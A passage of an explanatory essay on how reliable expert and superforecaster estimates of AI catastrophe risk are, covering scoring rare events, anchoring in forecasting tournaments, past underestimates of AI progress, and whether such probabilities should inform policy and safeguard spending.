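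The method works less well for unlikely events. Suppose two people forecast 20 possible disasters, each with a true chance of 5%. One says 1% every time and the other says 7%, which is closer to the truth. There is a 36% chance that none of the disasters happens, and in that case the person who said 1% gets the better score. Telling reliably which forecaster was closer would take a much longer list, and few comparable AI disasters occur.

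Skill at forecasting ordinary events should partly carry over to rare ones, because superforecasters have learned to check base rates and to avoid overreacting to vivid stories, which helps with both. But most of their practice came from questions about things that happen fairly often, such as elections, and it gave them little feedback on whether a 1% forecast should have been 0.1%.

A large forecasting tournament in 2022 used *reciprocal scoring* for questions that won't have an answer for decades. This method rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say, which discourages careless answers but also rewards errors that everyone shares. The organisers also gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were exactly 5%, which may have pulled some answers towards that number. Participants in the Delphi study saw charts of everyone else's answers between rounds,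 which could also have pulled their answers towards the group's.

Someone also has to decide whether an event counts. The Minab school strike had already met the institute's threshold of 50 deaths when the survey began, but it counts only if over-reliance on AI is enough to make it "AI-driven". The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

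Researchers can also misread the answers. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected an early report after readers found an error. The question had asked what share of the panel would later agree with a description of AI progress, not how likely the description was to turn out to be right.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts, which found that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average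 probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

Later surveys had the same problem, as the biorisk survey's forecasts for the virology test showed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The experts may still be underestimating it. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, if it does so this century.

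Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate the harm it will cause. But a wrong forecast about a test score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong forecast about deaths. AI passed the virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, yet it did not help novices complete the laboratory trial. Forecasters could underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much harm people will do with it, and the two errors could partly cancel out.

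Forecasts of the harm itself have almost no track record. If dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, spread evenly, the first year would pass without one about 95% of the time. The absence of such a catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence against the Delphi figure. The panel's cybercrime forecasts can be tested sooner, although losses that grow every year are easier to predict than a first disaster. The median expert expected reported losses for 2026 of $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, which can be checked against the FBI's next annual figure.

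More questions of this kind would help. RAND's forecasting site, for example, has a question about state-sponsored hacking that it will settle using credible news reports. If forecasters answered dozens of such questions each year, researchers could at least learn whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate moderate harms.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats the point. The frameworks they cite are guidelines for dams. An engineer estimating a dam's chance of failure can inspect it and consult records of similar dams. The Delphi figures have no such basis, and the researchers say the figures summarise expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They also say small changes to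 the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line. The count of 18 risks is therefore a poor basis for a legal limit.

The case for using the numbers is that officials have to set priorities with or without them. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if its probability were close to zero, and a published forecast at least lets critics challenge that assumption. The best available forecasts are also more informative than the most prominent individual warning, because they combine the views of people who disagree.

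Comparisons within one panel are more useful than its absolute figures. If every expert overstates the probabilities threefold, the panel will still be right that rapid progress makes a global catastrophe by 2050 about five times as likely as slow progress. The ranking of causes would also stay the same, and it gives utilities and software companies a reason to look for AI mistakes as well as attackers.

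A decision may not need a precise probability either. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 2% a year. The institute's forecast implies about 4% a year, but that includes events that kill 50 people and cost far less than $100 billion, so the chance of a $100 billion loss could still be below 2%. An equally effective safeguard that costs $100 million a year pays for itself if the chance is above 0.2%, so two people whose estimates differ tenfold could both have good reason to pay for it.
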